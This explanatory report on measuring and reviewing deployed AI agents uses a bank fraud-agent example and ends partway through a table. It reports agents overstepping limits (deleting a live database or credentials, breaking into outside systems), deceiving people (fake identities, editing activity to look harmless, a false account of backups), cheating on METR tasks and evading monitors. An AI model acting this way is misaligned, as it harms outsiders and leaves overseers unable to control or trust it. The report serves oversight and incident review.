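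These figures are better evidence of how missed attacks can go unnoticed than of how well current agents perform. All five designs used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and ran once on each alert. The alerts came from one four-day simulated attack, and two kinds of scanning accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The researchers also tested the improved system on the same alerts that had shown them what to fix, so it may do worse on new ones.

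### Who checks the checkers?

Re-checking an agent's decision is only useful if the reviewer decides independently. The security software company Elastic reports that agreement between its own triage agents and its analysts rose from 60% to 92% after it gave the agents more context, including analysts' reasons for closing earlier cases. But the analysts see the agent's verdict before they decide, and can accept it and close the case with one click. They may sometimes agree out of habit, and the figure doesn't show thefts or attacks that both the agent and the analyst missed.

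Independent reviewers make mistakes too. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system whose analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. When they review every alert instead of a small share, false alarms fall from 12.6% to 0.7%. Detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts wrongly dismiss some attacks that the software caught. These results are calculated, not observed in real analysts.

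Reviewers' mistakes matter more when misses are rare. A random sample of 1,000 closures at the bank probably contains only one missed theft. If the analysts wrongly reverse 1% of correct closures, they will also report about 10 thefts that never happened. A second person should therefore confirm each reversal before the bank counts it against the agent. Begimher and colleagues had two engineers label each test case, and the two disagreed on about 8% of cases.

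### How much evidence does a verdict need?

If an agent fails independently on each task with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 300 clean tasks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of *p* for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

An agent with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks completed without a failure gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate at this same 5% threshold, so the bound after 100 such tasks is about 3%. One failure in 300 tasks raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

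If the bank tolerates a failure rate of 1%, it should expect about three failures in 300 tasks from an acceptable agent, and sometimes four or five. Seven or more failures are hard to explain by chance, because an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would fail that often in only about 3% of such samples. One to six failures are too weak as evidence to show either that the agent is acceptable or that it is failing.

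Percentages from very small samples hide this uncertainty. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a study of language models in security work, reports that GPT-5 found 80% of the real alerts in one dataset, which was four out of five. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 28% to over 99%.

### Testing while the agent works

A bank that waits for a fixed sample may leave a failing agent at work for weeks. If it checks the error count after every task and acts the first time the count looks bad, the risk of wrongly judging a sound agent to be failing rises above the usual 5%, because each check is another opportunity for a bad count to occur by chance. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, solves this problem. Testing continues until the evidence crosses an upper or a lower limit.

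The bank has to choose two failure rates in advance. Suppose 1% is tolerable and 3% is unacceptable, and the bank accepts a 5% risk of error each way. It keeps a running score, which starts at zero:

- each failure adds ln(0.03 ÷ 0.01), or about 1.099
- each success subtracts ln(0.99 ÷ 0.97), or about 0.0204
- a score of ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.944, triggers a review
- a score of −2.944 clears the agent

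Three failures in the first 20 tasks give a score of 3 × 1.099 − 17 × 0.0204, which is just above 2.944, so the bank starts a review. If the agent has no failures, the score reaches the lower limit after 145 tasks. Each failure delays clearance by about 55 tasks.

| Failures so far | The bank starts a review if this failure comes by task | The bank clears the agent if it has no more failures by task |
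|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 145 |
| 1 | – | 200 |
| 2 | – | 254 |
| 3 | 20 | 309 |
| 4 | 75 | 364 |
| 5 | 129 | 419 |

An agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 23% chance of completing its first 145 tasks without a failure, so most acceptable agents need more than 145 tasks to pass. The test needs about 290 tasks on average for such an agent, and about 200 for one that fails 3% of the time. A test with a fixed sample size and the same chances of a wrong result needs roughly 500.

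*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's sequential test to AI agents. In its example, the test checks whether an agent still passes 90% of its tasks or has fallen to 80%. A fixed-sample test takes about 109 trials, while the sequential test takes about 52 on average if the agent still passes 90%. For an agent that has fallen to 80%, the paper gives an average of 34 trials, but the standard formula gives about 53.

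The test has weaknesses in live use. It assumes that the failure rate stays constant, so the bank has to restart it after clearing an agent. Otherwise, the test would not detect that the agent had later become less reliable. The bank also has to know whether each task succeeded. If customers take two months to report a theft, the bank can't yet count last week's alerts as successes and should leave them out until it knows the outcome.

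Newer methods relax some of these assumptions. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses confidence sequences, ranges for an unknown rate that stay valid however often someone checks them and whenever they stop checking. Researchers have developed the statistics, but according to the paper, nobody has yet applied these methods to the evidence used in governance.

A clean record on known kinds of failure also doesn't show how likely the agent is to fail in a new way. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the probability that the next case will reveal a kind of failure the testers have not seen. Testers can stop once the bound falls below their chosen limit. The simplest version assumes that test cases are drawn independently and at random from the same mix of cases, an assumption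 that would fail if a new type of fraud appeared.

### When 300 tasks are worth far fewer

Both the 1% bound and Wald's test require each task's result to be independent of the others. If the fraud agent handles 300 alerts from 60 shops, five from each, and its results within a shop are always the same, the bank has only 60 independent results. If the agent has made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is then about 5% instead of 1%.

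Test collections can also contain cases that are not independent. Begimher and colleagues built their 794 cases by varying 129 incident patterns, about six per pattern. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. If *r* were 0.5, the 794 cases would carry about as much information as 220 independent ones. The paper does not report the correlation, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

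Errors can also be correlated between agents, which matters if the bank uses one agent to check another. Of the 225 attack alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used, all five designs missed the same 26. If the designs had erred independently at the rates observed, they would have had about nine misses in common at most. A second agent still helped, since at least one design caught each of the other 199 attacks, but agreement between agents was weaker evidence than it appeared. This may be partly because all five designs used the same model.

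*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a sequential method that does not require steps to be independent. The organisation sets a limit on the chance of failure at each step, given everything that has happened so far, and tests whether the agent stays within it. This may suit systems of several agents. A reviewer who uses a simpler method can at least group related cases and count the groups instead of the individual cases. According to Hsu and colleagues, it is not yet known how many repeat tests an agent needs when its behaviour varies.

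### How sound agents get bad verdicts

A test with a low error rate can still wrongly flag many agents when most are sound. Suppose a bank has 100 agents, 10 of them failing, and its test misses 5% of failing agents and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. On average, it flags 9.5 of the failing agents and 4.5 of the 90 sound ones, so about a third of the flagged agents are sound. If only two of the 100 agents were failing, nearly three-quarters of the flagged agents would be sound. The same base-rate effect lowers the precision of fraud alerts.

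Retesting flagged agents on fresh cases greatly reduces false alarms. If the errors in the two tests are independent, only about 2% of the agents flagged both times are sound. But if the bank tests every agent each month and acts on any single bad result, a sound agent has a 46% chance of at least one bad result in a year.

An agent may make more errors than another because it gets harder cases. The AWS agent wrongly flagged 52.2% of harmless alerts about malicious files but only 17.3% of those about misconfigured systems. If 80% of the harmless alerts given to one copy of this agent concerned malicious files and the rest misconfigured systems, its false-positive rate would be about 45%. An identical copy given the reverse proportions would have a rate of about 24%. Reviewers should compare agents on the same type of case, or use each agent's rate for each type to calculate its overall rate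 on the same mix of cases.

The sepsis model's false alarm rate also differs between age groups. Tuttle and colleagues found that the model wrongly flagged 32.2% of stays without sepsis among patients over 69, compared with 0.8% among those under 34. A hospital with older patients would see many more false alarms from the same model.

A change in the mix of patients may also explain why the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. It paused them because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new patients could have made the model less accurate, but also notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short, so the pause may have been sensible even if the model had not become worse.

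**Chance and apparent recovery.** Suppose 100 sound agents each handle 200 tasks in a month and fail on 1% of them. The average agent has two failures, but there is about an 80% chance that the worst has six or more. Six failures in 200 tasks is 3%, the level the bank calls unacceptable. Next month the same agent will probably have about two failures, even if nobody changes it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the bank edits the agent's instructions after the bad month, it may credit the edit with an improvement that would have happened anyway. To judge the edit, the bank needs new cases and preferably an unedited copy of the agent for comparison.

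*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI agent that helped analysts at a university's security centre. The analysts kept the agent's verdict in 72 of 108 cases, so an organisation that treated every changed verdict as an error would report an error rate of 33%. Most of the changes were much less serious than that figure suggests. The agent called 40 cases uncertain, and 26 of the 36 changes came from analysts closing these cases as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned the same tunnelling service. The analysts knew this service was ordinary on a network full of students' own devices, but the agent had no way to look that up.

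The agent called an alert malicious and the analyst called it harmless in only seven cases. The researchers judged one of these to be a clear error by the agent and the other six to be matters of judgement. The study can't establish the agent's true error rate, because analysts chose which cases to give the agent. They also saw its reasoning before they decided, so they may have accepted some wrong verdicts. But the study shows why reviewers should read disputed cases before counting them as errors.

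### When one event is enough

Some failures call for a review the first time they happen. Statistical tests help when an organisation tolerates a certain rate of failure and needs to know whether the agent exceeds it, but for some actions the tolerable rate is zero. Suppose the fraud agent freezes one customer's account without authority while handling 50,000 alerts. That single case disproves the bank's assumption that the agent could not freeze accounts, even though the failure rate is only 0.002% and Wald's test would have cleared the agent long before.

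Hsu and colleagues call such conditions floors, and an agent that fails one does not pass, however good its average results are. Their anti-money-laundering agent would fail if it attempted a forbidden action such as closing a case, even if the bank's software blocked the attempt, or if it invented a fact in a draft. They reason similarly about a shared platform that is supposed to limit every agent built on it. If one agent exceeds the limit, the claim is disproved for the whole platform.

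Even before anyone knows how often an agent does something, a single event can justify a review, and an immediate suspension if the agent could do the same thing again. One event provides very little evidence about the agent's general failure rate. The organisation still has to confirm that the event happened as reported, since a log entry or a customer's complaint can be mistaken, and find out whether the same credentials or instructions would allow a repeat.

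## When has an agent acted outside its authority, and how serious is it?

An out-of-protocol action is one that the organisation forbade or never authorised, whether or not it did harm. To recognise one, reviewers have to know the limits of the agent's authority, but its credentials, its instructions and its owner's intentions may each set a different one. Suppose the fraud agent can add notes to any case in the bank, and it adds a note to a mortgage file. Its credentials allow this and its instructions may not mention mortgages, but its owner never meant it to work on them.

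### Four ways to exceed authority

Explicit prohibitions are the easiest to check. Hsu and colleagues want every deployment to have two written lists, one of permitted kinds of action and one of prohibited kinds. For example, their anti-money-laundering agent may not share a customer's data outside the case it is working on. To see whether it did, reviewers need only compare the log with the list of prohibited actions.

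An agent can also leave its assigned domain while taking only permitted kinds of action. The anti-money-laundering agent covers alerts about splitting money into small transactions to avoid attention and about moving it rapidly between accounts. Alerts about sanctions evasion are outside its domain. If it drafts a recommendation on one, it is doing its usual task on a type of case for which the bank has no evidence that it works. Hsu and colleagues expect an agent to recognise such a case and halt, refuse or pass it to a person.

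In other cases, the agent uses access that it technically has but that nobody authorised it to use. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a paper on agents that share computer systems, defines a violation as an action that changes something and that the software permits but the agent's instructions don't assign to it. The paper compares this to an engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked. Nothing blocked the engineer, but IT departments call this an unauthorised change and treat it as an incident. According to the paper, narrower permissions can't prevent all such violations, because no organisation rewrites its access rules for every task.

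That definition leaves out actions that only read data. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) also counts reading from sensitive locations that the testers listed in advance, which suits a bank better. If the fraud agent browses a celebrity's transactions, it changes nothing but still breaches their privacy. Such actions can look helpful. In an experiment from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one of the unauthorised actions was reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget.

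Finally, an agent can achieve a permitted goal by a forbidden method. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, calls this cheating and defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The fraud agent would be doing something similar if it copied its recommendation from an old, similar alert instead of checking the customer's history as required, even if the recommendation was right.

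Agents can cross a limit gradually. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that read a little more data than the task needs, use a tool for a new purpose, include another person's records or schedule follow-up work for a one-off task. Each step seems reasonable, so reviewers have to read the whole run to find where the agent exceeded its authority.

Estimates of how common these violations are depend on the definition. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that actions outside the task made up 7.5% of the failures users had reported, and consequential actions taken without asking made up 4.2%. Adding bypassed security controls, departures from the agent's role and unauthorised delegation to other agents brings the total to about 14%. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found boundary violations in 261 of 695 cases, or 38%, but it counted anything beyond what the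 user understood they had delegated. Both figures are shares of collected failures, so they do not show how often agents exceed their authority in normal work.

### When the instructions are unclear

In one test from *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Code, using the model Sonnet 4.6, received a casually worded prompt to clean up a directory of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was the only copy of the credentials for a live system. The agent deleted all five, and still passed the test's success check because the rubbish was gone. According to the paper, a cautious agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest.

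Whoever writes a vague prompt shares the blame when an agent exceeds its authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) lists situations that lead agents to do this. In some, the instruction gives a goal but no stopping point, or can reasonably be read in two ways. In others, the permitted method takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or someone without authority presents an action as urgent. If reviewers find that the instructions were vague, the owner may be held responsible for the loss, and the remedy may be a better instruction.

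The bank still has to restrict or suspend the agent before anyone settles who was at fault, because the same credentials and vague instruction could lead to a repeat.

Reviewers can test how far an agent's instructions contributed to an incident. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, when a misconfiguration meant that they did, and didn't specify which systems they could attack. Anthropic restarted the models from partway through the recorded runs with different evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when given added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous. The two experiments changed different things, so they can't be used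 to rank the models. But they suggest that clearer instructions would have made the Opus incident much less likely, while the Mythos incident also needed a remedy outside the prompt.

### The twelve classes of action

Hsu and colleagues sort everything an agent can do into twelve classes, mainly by how hard the action is to undo.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read or retrieve | Search a customer's transactions | Not applicable |
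| 2. Analyse or compute | Score an alert | Not applicable |
| 3. Draft for a person | Write an explanation for an analyst | Fully reversible |
| 4. Recommend or route | Recommend closing an alert | Fully reversible |
| 5. Write to internal records | Add a case note | Reversible |
| 6. Submit or commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible |
| 7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
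| 8. Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partially reversible |
| 9. Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| 10. File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and increases risk |
| 12. Delegate or create agents | Give credentials to another agent | Increases what agents can do |

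The order does not strictly follow how easily each action can be reversed, since a bank can unblock a card more easily than it can take back a message to a customer. Changing permissions and creating agents come last because they increase the damage that later mistakes can do. An agent that gives itself write access may not have harmed anyone yet, but its next wrong decision could change a customer's record.

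On this scale alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads data is less risky than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval. But an agent that only reads data can still leak it, and a bank cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's records to an outsider. Hsu and colleagues leave data leaks out of the scale and record data sensitivity separately.

An action's class is only a guide to how reversible it was in a particular case. The table has no example of deletion, so reviewers might class the deletion of the credentials file as a change to internal records. Such changes are normally reversible, but this one was not because there was no other copy. Several agents can also combine to do something that none of them is allowed to do alone. If one retrieves account details, another prepares a payment and a third submits it, the system as a whole has moved funds, and Hsu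 and colleagues would assess it on that basis.

### Grading a single violation

The compliance and harm-severity scores described earlier summarise many tasks, but reviewers also need to grade individual events. The grade depends mainly on whether the organisation can reverse the action, how many people it affected, what harm it did, and whether the agent stopped or reported itself. The table below grades three violations on this basis. The bank example is invented, the other two come from Anthropic's assessment, and the grades are illustrative.

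| | Fraud agent blocks the wrong customer's card | Anthropic's internal research model breaks into outside accounts | Claude Mythos 5 publishes harmful software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The bank can unblock the card, but not recover a missed purchase | The owners can shut the model out, but cannot undo the intrusion | The library can remove the software, but not undo its effects on systems that installed it |
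| People affected | One customer | Outsiders with no connection to the test | The owners of 15 systems that installed it, and a security company |
| Actual harm | Inconvenience | Unauthorised access | Unauthorised access, including to the security company's database |
| Stopped or reported itself | Reported the error within minutes | Stopped once its reasoning identified the systems as real | Continued |
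| Grade | Moderate | Serious | Very serious |

An agent that stops has usually done less harm, but stopping once is weak evidence that it will stop again. When Anthropic reran the research model from points in the same incident, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. Reviewers can therefore credit the agent for limiting the damage, but they should not restore its access on the basis of that decision alone.

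An agent's own explanation is also weak evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. After more experiments, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. An organisation should treat its first severity grade as provisional, particularly if the grade depends on what the agent wrote about its own motives.

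### How to count near misses

In July 2026 an AI agent in a cybersecurity test tried to get harmful code into a real open-source software project. It created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, and when its proposed change was challenged in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the episode as the most serious event in the test and identifies no resulting real-world harm, but the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, still lists the case.

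This attempt failed only because someone else intervened, so when reviewers decide what the agent may do next, they should ask what would have happened if the attempt had succeeded. A grade based only on actual harm would be low, which may be right for compensation because nobody lost anything. Hsu and colleagues already count blocked attempts in their floors, and they also recommend reporting how many prohibited actions the agent attempted and how many the controls blocked.

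How serious a blocked action is depends partly on what stopped it. If the bank's software reliably blocks transfers that the agent is not allowed to make, a blocked attempt shows that the agent is faulty but also that the control works. AISI says that several of its cases came close to harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Such a near miss should be graded almost as severely as the harm it could have caused, because the next maintainer may be less careful.

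Reviewers should group repeated attempts, as they would other related cases. If an agent attempts the same blocked transfer 40 times in one case, the attempts probably have a single cause. One attempt in each of 40 different cases would suggest a much wider problem.

### Nineteen actions or 8% of runs?

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two simulated computer networks. It found that models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs.

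| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate attacks. Agents misbehaved in 8% of runs overall, but the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and zero for the five other models together. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so some of the 10 runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

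Incident rates depend heavily on which runs are searched and what counts as an incident. Anthropic's investigation searched about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs involved in its first three incidents, a rate of roughly 0.004%. AISI's rate was about 2,000 times higher, but this doesn't show that its agents were that much more dangerous. Anthropic searched every transcript in which it thought the model could have obtained internet access, while AISI gave all its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic counted break-ins to outside systems, whereas AISI counted any action beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of relevant transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident.

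Neither percentage can be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and the task was to attack a network. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules, although agents sometimes misbehaved with correct prompts too. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. It can't yet say how far the agents were treating real people as part of a fictional exercise.

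A bank's fraud agent would normally have its filters on, limited internet access and no instruction to attack anything, so it should behave this way much less often. The test cannot show how much less often, or that it would never happen. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but organisations without suitable monitoring might not notice it. The test shows that this behaviour is possible, which is enough reason to check whether an agent has internet access it does not need.

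### How scoring rules change the verdict

Testers have to decide how to score an agent that reaches the right result by a forbidden method. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model obtained hidden material that contained the expected answer.

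| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this rule puts GPT-5.6 about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the most generous rule gives it nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

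Each of the three rules for scoring runs in which the model cheated has a different bias. Counting them as failures may underestimate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for this measurement. All three rules depend on METR noticing the cheating, since undetected cheating is scored as an ordinary success.

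The choice of rule can also change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose the bank tests both on 100 alerts. Agent A gets 60 right by permitted methods and another 15 by forbidden shortcuts, and fails on 25. Agent B gets 62 right by permitted methods and fails on 38.

| Treatment of shortcuts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60% | 62% |
| Discarded | 71% | 62% |
| Count as successes | 75% | 62% |

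When deciding on an agent's authority, the bank should count shortcuts as failures, because it needs to know how much work the agent can do within the rules. It should also report shortcuts separately, because the success rate alone doesn't show how often an agent broke the rules. Agent A's success rate is only two points lower than Agent B's, but Agent A broke the rules in 15 cases and Agent B in none.

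### When real-time detection is worth its cost

The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing unusual network traffic, but the alert came from general security monitoring, not from a system following the agents' work. AISI now plans to monitor such tests as they run.

Partnership on AI is a non-profit that works with companies, universities and civil-society groups. Its report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or alerts a person. The report argues that the need for such monitoring depends on how serious a failure could be, whether the organisation could reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has, for example to choose its own tools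 or keep information between sessions. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures.

These costs and benefits can be compared for each action. Monitoring pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *f* × *r*

where *p* is the chance that an action is a violation, *d* is the share of violations the monitor catches in time, and *L* is the loss that prompt detection prevents. On the other side, *c* is the cost of monitoring one action, *f* is the monitor's false-positive rate, and *r* is the cost of checking a flag.

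Suppose an agent releases payments, and one in 10,000 is a violation. If the monitor catches 80% of violations and prevents a loss of $5,000 each time, it saves an average of $0.40 per payment. If it wrongly flags 1% of payments and each check costs $10, false alarms cost $0.10 per payment. Monitoring is then worthwhile if it costs less than $0.30 per payment to run.

For an agent that only adds notes to cases, finding a bad note immediately instead of the next day might save $20. With the other figures unchanged, monitoring would save less than a cent per note, which is less than the false alarms would cost, so a nightly check would be enough. Reversibility matters so much because *L* includes only the loss that a later check could not recover.

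The estimate of *p* is the least reliable part of the calculation, because serious violations are rare and an organisation may never have seen one. It may therefore be worth monitoring an action that could cause a very large loss, even when the best estimate of *p* is low. Removing a permission the agent does not need usually takes fewer resources than monitoring its use.

Srikumar, who leads Partnership on AI's safety programme, argues that such limits are not enough, because they assume the organisation can predict how the agent will fail. She also says the cybersecurity industry's experience shows that monitoring built after a breach always costs more than monitoring built in advance. That is a good reason to plan monitoring early, but it doesn't show that every agent needs it, since a low-risk agent may never cause a serious incident.

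Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its incidents. It reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This suggests that a monitor should check an agent's actions as well as its explanations. However, Anthropic built the monitors itself, and the incidents were already known. An organisation choosing a monitor would also need to know how often it interrupts harmless work.

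Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because each can catch different failures. A wire transfer has to be checked before the bank releases the money. Catching gradual drift requires a check across steps, because each step may look fine on its own.

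## How does a formal review establish what went wrong?

There is no agreed procedure for reviewing an AI agent, so an organisation has to borrow methods from other fields. Security teams know how to contain a break-in and preserve evidence, and software engineers know how to reconstruct how an outage happened. A review of an agent needs both skills. It also needs repeated tests, because an agent can behave differently each time it handles the same case.

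The best-documented example is a break-in in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and about 700 of the agents under test took part. The incident was far larger than anything a bank is likely to face. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a joint report the same day.

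### Who may call a review, and when?

A review can start automatically after an agent's error count crosses a statistical limit or after a single forbidden action. People also need a way to request one for reasons nobody listed in advance. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a handbook by Google engineers, has fixed triggers for reviewing an outage, such as any data loss, and also lets anyone with a stake in the event request a review. At the bank, an analyst who keeps correcting the fraud agent could make such a request. Someone other than the agent's owner should decide whether to grant it, since owners may be reluctant to question an agent they chose.

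According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using such a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

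The repairs in July closed only the gaps that OpenAI had found in the service and did not change the agents' behaviour. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI connected its agents to it only on 20 July.

OpenAI has since changed its rule for stopping a test. Staff who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A bank could apply the same principle by letting the person on duty suspend the fraud agent immediately. Someone more senior would decide later whether to open a full review.

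### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

The first task is to prevent further harm. The bank revokes the fraud agent's credentials and passes its alerts to analysts. It also has to find every other copy of the agent, which can be difficult. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work using the family of research models behind the incident was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

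Before anyone repairs the agent, someone outside its team should copy the logs and the exact configuration. The copy should include the model version and settings, instructions, tools, permissions, memory contents and the data as the agent saw it. If the owner rewrites a vague instruction without keeping a copy, nobody can later test whether the original instruction caused the failure.

Containment can also make later tests harder. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main research model, so neither its researchers nor the reviewers could run it during the outside investigation. That may have been the right choice for a model that could break out of its test environment. But for an ordinary fraud agent, the bank can keep a working copy that connects only to test systems.

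The logs also need protection from the agent. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, in a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

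### Building a timeline

A timeline puts the agent's actions, the responses of other systems and people's decisions in one sequence. It should give the source of each entry and mark any gaps. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to estimate most of the times in the timeline for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, because OpenAI's transcripts gave only rough start and end times for each agent's run. They found moments when an agent had looked up the time, estimated the times of the actions in between, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

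The reviewers also tested whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Most of the transcripts were missing, and a larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered only about 30% of the activity. After OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simpler, broader search, the reviewers could match 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent.

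The bank can do the same on a small scale. It could take 100 of the agent's case notes at random from the case system and look for each one in the agent's log. If 20 are missing from the log, the reviewers know it is incomplete before they draw conclusions from it.

### Checking the agent's own account

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him, by his account, that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

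The agent may have been wrong about how Replit's backups worked, and its statement is no evidence that it meant to deceive. Either way, a reviewer who accepted the statement would have given up on data that still existed. The agent's claim that it had panicked is just as unreliable, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action without any access to what caused it. That explanation would also have drawn attention away from the more useful fact that the agent was able to delete live data. Replit's chief executive later announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

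Reviewers should check each statement by an agent against evidence that does not come from the agent. The database log can show what the agent deleted and when, and the stored conversation can show whether it was told to stop. Someone has to try a rollback to find out whether it works, preferably on a copy of the data.

Reasoning that the agent wrote during the run is more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards, because it can show what information the agent was using at the time. Reviewers still need to check that reasoning against what the agent did. In the Hugging Face case, one agent submitted a harmful code change under a harmless-sounding description. Wijk and colleagues had delegated most of the reading to analysis agents, and the one that summarised this episode did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of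 the two models involved in the break-in, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. A person therefore has to check AI-written summaries against the record too.

### Why one replay proves little

To replay a case, reviewers run a copy of the agent on the recorded input, with test versions of its tools so that it can't affect real customers. They have to use the data as it stood on the day. If the customer's file now contains a report of the theft, the agent will probably recognise the theft, and reviewers will learn nothing about its original mistake.

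Suppose the fraud agent's credentials wrongly allowed it to close cases, and it closed an alert about a real theft. The reviewers replay the alert once, and the agent leaves the case open. If the agent closes this alert in 30% of runs, a single replay had a 70% chance of missing the failure. Testing a repair with a single run has the same problem. If the owner edits the agent's instructions and reruns the alert once, an edit that has no effect will appear to work 70% of the time.

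If an agent makes a mistake in 30% of runs, an edit that doesn't fix it would give ten clean replays in a row only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). Rarer mistakes require far more replays, about 300 clean ones for a mistake that the agent makes in one run out of 100.

A single replay that reproduces the failure shows that this deployment can fail in this way, but not how often it does. Reviewers can save time by restarting the agent from just before the mistake, as Anthropic did after its own incidents. However, this tests only the last decision, not the path that led to it.

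### Changing one part at a time

Once the reviewers know how often the original deployment fails, they can change only one part and replay the case. In this invented example, the bank replays the alert 40 times with each version.

| Version | Runs in which the agent tried to close the case | Runs in which it succeeded |
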